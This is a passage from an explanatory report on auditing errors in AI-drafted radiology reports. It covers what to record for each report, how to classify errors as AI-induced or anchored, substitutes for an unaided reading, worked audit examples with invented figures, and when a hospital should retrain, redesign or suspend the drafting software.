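| Northwell aneurysms | On every scan | Yes | Only where it differed from the AI | Not described | Baseline errors and AI errors |
| Blinded scoring of reports | The original reports | Yes | No report combined the two | Yes | Baseline errors and draft errors |
| Mosaic | Before deployment | Yes | No published results | Yes | Draft errors and radiologists' misses |
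| Penda | First entries, plus a group with the AI hidden | Yes | A sample of 5,666 | Yes | Total errors |
| Reporting systems | No | Rarely | Only after someone noticed an error | No | Noticed errors of unknown cause |

Across the cases, people and AI make partly different mistakes, and in most of them wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. The evidence for this loss of accuracy includes the prescribing and mammography experiments and a randomised study cited in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. In that study, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points from their baseline, and AI-generated explanations did not reduce the harm.

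The studies of finished reports and notes nevertheless found total errors unchanged or lower, which is possible because correct AI output prevents errors.

At Mayo, AI drafts contained more errors than radiologists' own reports, but Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports fewer errors in its AI drafts. The systems, patients and reviewers all differed, so a hospital can't assume that either result applies to its own drafts.

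*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a Chinese study outside these eight cases, produced nearly all the necessary records. Two junior radiologists reported the images of each of its 296 patients, one with an AI draft and one without. Quality scores were higher with the draft and varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.80, so the drafts may have mainly prevented poor reports. But the main results are average scores, which don't show how many draft errors the radiologist with the draft kept and the one without it avoided.

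### What to record for every report

The scheme below combines methods from these cases. It is a synthesis, not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

For every report, the hospital should store:

- the AI version, its settings and the information it received
- the AI draft exactly as the screen displayed it, or a note that the software withheld it
- the clinician's edits, including a decision to discard the draft
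- the signed text and any later addendum
- the times at which the clinician opened the images, saw the draft and signed

Northwestern's monitoring database already logs the AI's output, whether the radiologist used the draft, the final report and the timing, according to Huang and colleagues. The model's input included the name of the interpreting radiologist, so the same X-ray could have produced different drafts for different radiologists. A hospital that kept only the image and the model's version number might be unable to recreate the draft the radiologist saw.

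*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, a software company's design with no clinical results, also recommends recording the versions of prompts, templates and interface logic. A new screen layout could change how often radiologists catch errors even if the model stays the same.

### Assigning an error to a category

Reviewers answer five questions in a fixed order:

1. **Is the signed report wrong?** Two reviewers examine the images, earlier scans and clinical information before they read the report. They don't know what the draft contained or what happened to the patient. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
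2. **What kind of error is it, and how serious?** It may be an omission, an invented finding, a wrong detail or the wrong degree of certainty.
3. **Does the draft contain the same error?** Only at this point does anyone open the draft. If neither text mentions a finding, both contain the same omission.
4. **If the draft does not contain the error, was it right, wrong in another way, or hidden?**
5. **If the draft does contain it, do fresh readers make the same error?** These are radiologists who read the examination without seeing the draft or the signed report.

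The answers lead to one of these categories:

| Category | Draft | Fresh readers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable AI-induced error | Same error as the report | Most avoid it |
| Shared error | Same error as the report | Most repeat it |
| Possible anchoring | Wrong in a different way | Most are closer to the truth |
| Editing slip or rejected correct draft | Right | Not needed |
| Baseline error | Hidden from the clinician | Not needed |

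The kind of error, its severity and its origin should be separate labels, because a harmless omission and a dangerous one can have the same cause. Sun and colleagues used similar separate labels for senior radiologists' revisions of trainees' drafts. GPT-4o first listed the differences between each draft and its revision, and a radiologist then removed its mistakes and added the differences it had missed. A hospital could divide the work for the third question the same way.

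The total number of errors is a more reliable measure than the number of serious ones. In Corbière and colleagues' benchmark, radiologists marked an average of 0.1 errors per reading in reports with no planted errors and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. Their totals tracked the number of planted errors about as closely as they tracked each other. But the radiologists considered most of the supposedly serious errors insignificant. An audit should report both numbers and give examples of errors its reviewers considered serious.

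A better image, such as a CT scan, can settle some disputes over an X-ray report. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists, blinded to the source, scored reports from five AI models and from radiologists, and scored hallucinations separately. But a CT can't show whether a radiologist could reasonably have seen a missed finding on the X-ray.

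Reviewers also need to be able to conclude that they were wrong. Cognita Imaging, the Mosaic subsidiary that builds its drafting models, has an 18-month, $1.29 million FDA contract to test language models as a "jury" for radiology reports. When the jury's results reveal an important disagreement, radiologists will decide whether the AI report, the jury or the original report is at fault. In an audit, reviewers should withdraw a mistaken finding before they see the draft. Otherwise, a draft that agrees with the signed report could persuade them that a real error was correct.

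### Propagated text and anchored judgement

Reviewers can label an error as propagated if it appears in both the draft and the signed report, but that match alone is not enough to label it as AI-induced or as automation bias. They should not record automation bias for a single report, because the evidence for it is a higher error rate across many cases when clinicians can see wrong output than when they can't.

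Classifying an error as anchoring requires evidence of what the clinician would have concluded without seeing the AI draft, such as a measurement recorded before the draft appeared. If there is no such evidence, a signed figure that falls between the draft's figure and the true one could be an ordinary mistake.

Auditors can still estimate how common anchoring is by checking the direction of many errors. Suppose that 100 signed measurements are wrong and also differ from a wrong draft, and that 70 of them are on the draft's side of the true value. When fresh readers measure the same lesions wrongly, 55 percent of their values are on that side (all figures invented). If *q* is the share of the signed errors that are due to anchoring, then

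*q* + 0.55(1 − *q*) = 0.70

because all anchored errors fall on the draft's side, as do 55 percent of the others. This gives a *q* of about one-third. Comparing with fresh readers is important because a blurred edge could make both people and software underestimate a lesion.

### Four substitutes for the unaided reading

| Substitute | Same clinician | Same case | Main bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
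| Committed first reading | Yes | Yes | Clinicians may read differently when they expect AI output | Much of the time that drafts save |
| Randomly withheld drafts | Usually | No | Clinicians notice that the draft is missing | Slower reporting and a second sample to review |
| Shadow-mode history | Usually | No | Patients, staff and skills change | Later introduction and prompt review of hidden warnings |
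| Fresh readers | No | Yes | Skills and working conditions differ | Several extra readings per case |

**A committed first reading** provides the most direct evidence about one person and one case, but it takes time. In the Chinese study, reports took an average of 148 seconds without a draft and 121 with one. A radiologist who wrote a full report before checking a draft would lose that 27-second saving and spend extra time on the check. Recording only the main findings is quicker but provides no baseline for findings that weren't recorded.

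With some systems, getting a first reading takes no extra work because the clinician has already finished when the AI's output appears. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), a systematic review, distinguishes tools that draft text from tools that edit or structure existing text. With an editing tool, the clinician's own text is the first reading.

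In a breast screening programme described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, software checked mammograms after two radiologists had agreed not to recall the woman. If it flagged the mammogram, an arbitrator made the final decision. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. The software's output could not have misled the two radiologists, since they had already decided. But they might have become less careful if they expected the software to catch cancers they missed, and a false flag could have led the arbitrator to recall a healthy woman.

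**Randomly withholding drafts** gives the best estimate of the overall effect but can't show whether a particular error was AI-induced. A sham AI, as in Jinling Hospital's *IDEAL Study*, would keep radiologists from noticing that the draft is missing, but a sham draft is harder to make because a text that calls everything normal would be wrong for many patients and could itself cause errors.

**Shadow-mode history** is inexpensive to use once a hospital has it, but it is most useful in the first months after drafts appear, before it goes out of date.

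**Fresh readers** are the only substitute that can label an individual error long after the report was signed. They should have the same earlier scans and clinical information as the original radiologist. They should also report the whole examination, because asking them whether there is a nodule in the left lung would make them look for one. If every case contained an error, they would search unusually hard, so the auditor should mix in ordinary cases.

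If the auditor adds four ordinary cases for each of 16 errors and has three people read all 80 cases, there will be 240 readings. For X-rays, they would take about ten hours at the Chinese study's average time for unaided reports. For CT, they would take 38 hours at the median of 573 seconds in Acosta and colleagues' template group.

A sensible combination is to withhold a small share of drafts to estimate the rate and have fresh readers label the errors that reviewers find.

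### One quarter's audit

In an invented example, a hospital signs 30,000 reports with visible AI drafts in a quarter, and experts review a random 1,000. They confirm 40 errors, with no more than one per report. Sixteen of these errors also appear in the AI drafts. Most fresh readers avoid 10 of those 16 and repeat the other six.

| Category | Errors | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
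| Probable AI-induced | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Shared | 6 | 0.6% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Not traced to the draft | 24 | 2.4% | 1.6–3.5% |
| All confirmed errors | 40 | 4.0% | 3.0–5.4% |

The hospital therefore signed about 300 reports with a probable AI-induced error, though the true number could plausibly be from about 160 to 550. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by reviewers or fresh readers. If the auditors had sampled some groups more heavily, they would have had to weight the results.

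The AI may still have influenced some of the 24 errors classed as "not traced to the draft." If four of them are measurements that err in the same direction as the draft, and anchoring caused all four, the AI-induced rate rises from 1.0 to 1.4 percent. The 24 may also include editing slips.

The bigger problem is that the fresh readers will avoid some errors that the AI didn't cause, and those errors will be wrongly labeled "AI-induced". Radiologists are inconsistent, so one might have made the same error without a draft even if most others would have avoided it.

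Withheld drafts provide a check. Suppose the hospital repeats the audit for a year with the same results each quarter, and also reviews 1,000 reports a quarter for which the draft was hidden:

| Over one year | Draft visible | Draft hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Same error in draft and report | 64 | 28 |
| Of these, avoided by most fresh readers | 40 | 7 |

Fresh readers avoided seven of the 28 errors that the AI can't have caused, so about a quarter of ordinary errors would look AI-induced. If *q* is the share of the 64 errors that really were AI-induced, and fresh readers avoid all of those, then *q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 40/64. So *q* is one-half, or 32 errors, a rate of 0.8 percent.

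Subtracting the 28 from the 64 gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on fresh readers: 36 errors, or 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.4 percent. In this example, the quarterly figure of 1.0 percent was slightly too high but roughly the right size. If the two methods had disagreed widely, the auditors would have had reason to distrust the labels.

Finding the errors takes far more work than labelling them. At a hypothetical five minutes per review, two reviewers would need a combined 167 hours to each read the quarter's 1,000 reports. A hospital should also mix the same 50 old reports into every quarter's sample. If reviewers mark more errors in the old reports than before, a rise in the error rate may be due to stricter reviewing.

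### Turning a label into a probability

The majority rule treats an error that all three fresh readers avoid the same as one that only two avoid. Auditors can preserve the difference by using the share of fresh readers who avoid an error as the estimated probability that it was AI-induced. The 16 errors in the quarterly audit might divide as follows:

| Fresh readers who avoid the error | Number of errors | Probability | Expected AI-induced errors |
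|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 2 of 3 | 5 | 67% | 3.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 4 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Total | 16 | | 9.7 |

The expected total is 9.7, close to the 10 from the majority rule, although only seven of the 16 errors had a unanimous result.

Three readers are too few to justify a probability of 100 percent, however. If half of all radiologists would make a certain error, three chosen at random would all avoid it one time in eight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary reader who avoids the error and one who repeats it. The probabilities then become 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. If nine readers all avoided the error, the probability would be 10/11, or 91 percent.

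Adding fresh readers makes individual labels more certain but doesn't make up for a small sample, since even perfect labels would leave a quarterly rate based on about ten errors. For estimating the rate, an extra hour is usually better spent reviewing more reports than getting a fourth opinion on the same 16. These probabilities also need the correction from withheld drafts, because they too include ordinary inconsistency in the AI's apparent effect.

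### When to retrain, redesign or suspend

The right response depends on whether the drafts got worse or the radiologists caught fewer of their errors.

If the same mistake recurs across drafts, the model needs correcting. Five omitted rib fractures among the ten probable AI-induced errors would be enough reason to search other drafts for the same omission. If the search confirms the pattern, the supplier should retrain or correct the model, and the hospital could stop using it to draft reports on those examinations until a test on the hospital's own scans shows that the correction worked.

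If the drafts are no worse but the retained-error rate has risen, the hospital should change the interface or the way clinicians use it. For example, it could stop the software from filling in normal findings until the radiologist has opened the relevant images. The evidence for any particular remedy is thin. Explanations did not help in the randomised study. In Milan, heatmaps seemed to help, but reading first made little difference. The hospital should therefore give the new interface to a random half of its radiologists and compare how many draft errors each half retains. If one person accounts for most of the retained errors, individual training may be enough, but a handful of errors in a quarter is not enough to be sure.

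Suspension is appropriate if the software's drafts increase the total rate of serious errors or repeatedly cause a dangerous error that radiologists don't catch. The hospital should set these limits before it sees any results, because managers who like the software may otherwise excuse bad results.

Waiting for statistical proof would often take too long. If probable AI-induced errors rose from 10 one quarter to 20 the next, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase would run from about −1 to 21, so even a doubling could be due to chance. If the errors are minor, the hospital can wait another quarter. If they are serious, such as repeatedly missed bleeding in the brain, it should immediately suspend AI drafting for that type of scan and investigate. A mistaken pause would slow reporting and allow any errors that the drafts would have prevented. A hospital that has withheld drafts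 at random already has estimates of both effects.

Someone must have the authority to make this decision. Carey describes a standing AI Quality Oversight Process at Northwell for its lung-clot software, which covered 19 hospitals and 20 imaging centres. A similar group could receive the quarterly results and order the pause.

### Limits of attributing a single error

A radiologist or software company could object that all these labels are guesses, since nobody observed the unaided reading. Reviewers may also think an error was obvious because they already know the answer, or blame the AI because they have seen its incorrect sentence.

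The objection is correct for a single error. Even if two of three fresh readers avoid a mistake, the radiologist who signed the report might still have made it. A hospital should not discipline someone, or tell a patient that the software caused the harm, based on such a label. A recorded first reading would be much stronger evidence, but the clinician could still have changed their mind for another reason.

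Rates of AI-induced error are easier to defend than judgements about what caused individual errors. If 30 errors each have a two-in-three chance of being AI-induced, and those chances are accurate, about 20 of them were AI-induced, even though nobody can say which. Comparing visible and hidden drafts doesn't require reviewers to judge the cause of any error. They only have to decide, before they know which group a report came from, whether it was wrong.

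Blinding also limits hindsight bias, because reviewers don't know the patient's outcome and fresh readers don't know which cases contain an error. Cases found through complaints and lawsuits come to light because of a bad outcome, so auditors should investigate them but keep them out of the random sample used to calculate the error rate.

If all the fresh readers are senior specialists, they will avoid errors that the department's other radiologists would have made alone, and the audit will attribute too many errors to the AI. Reviewing 40,000 reports instead of 4,000 would reduce the effect of chance but not this bias. The fresh readers should therefore come from the same rota as the radiologists who signed the reports, and should include those who work nights.
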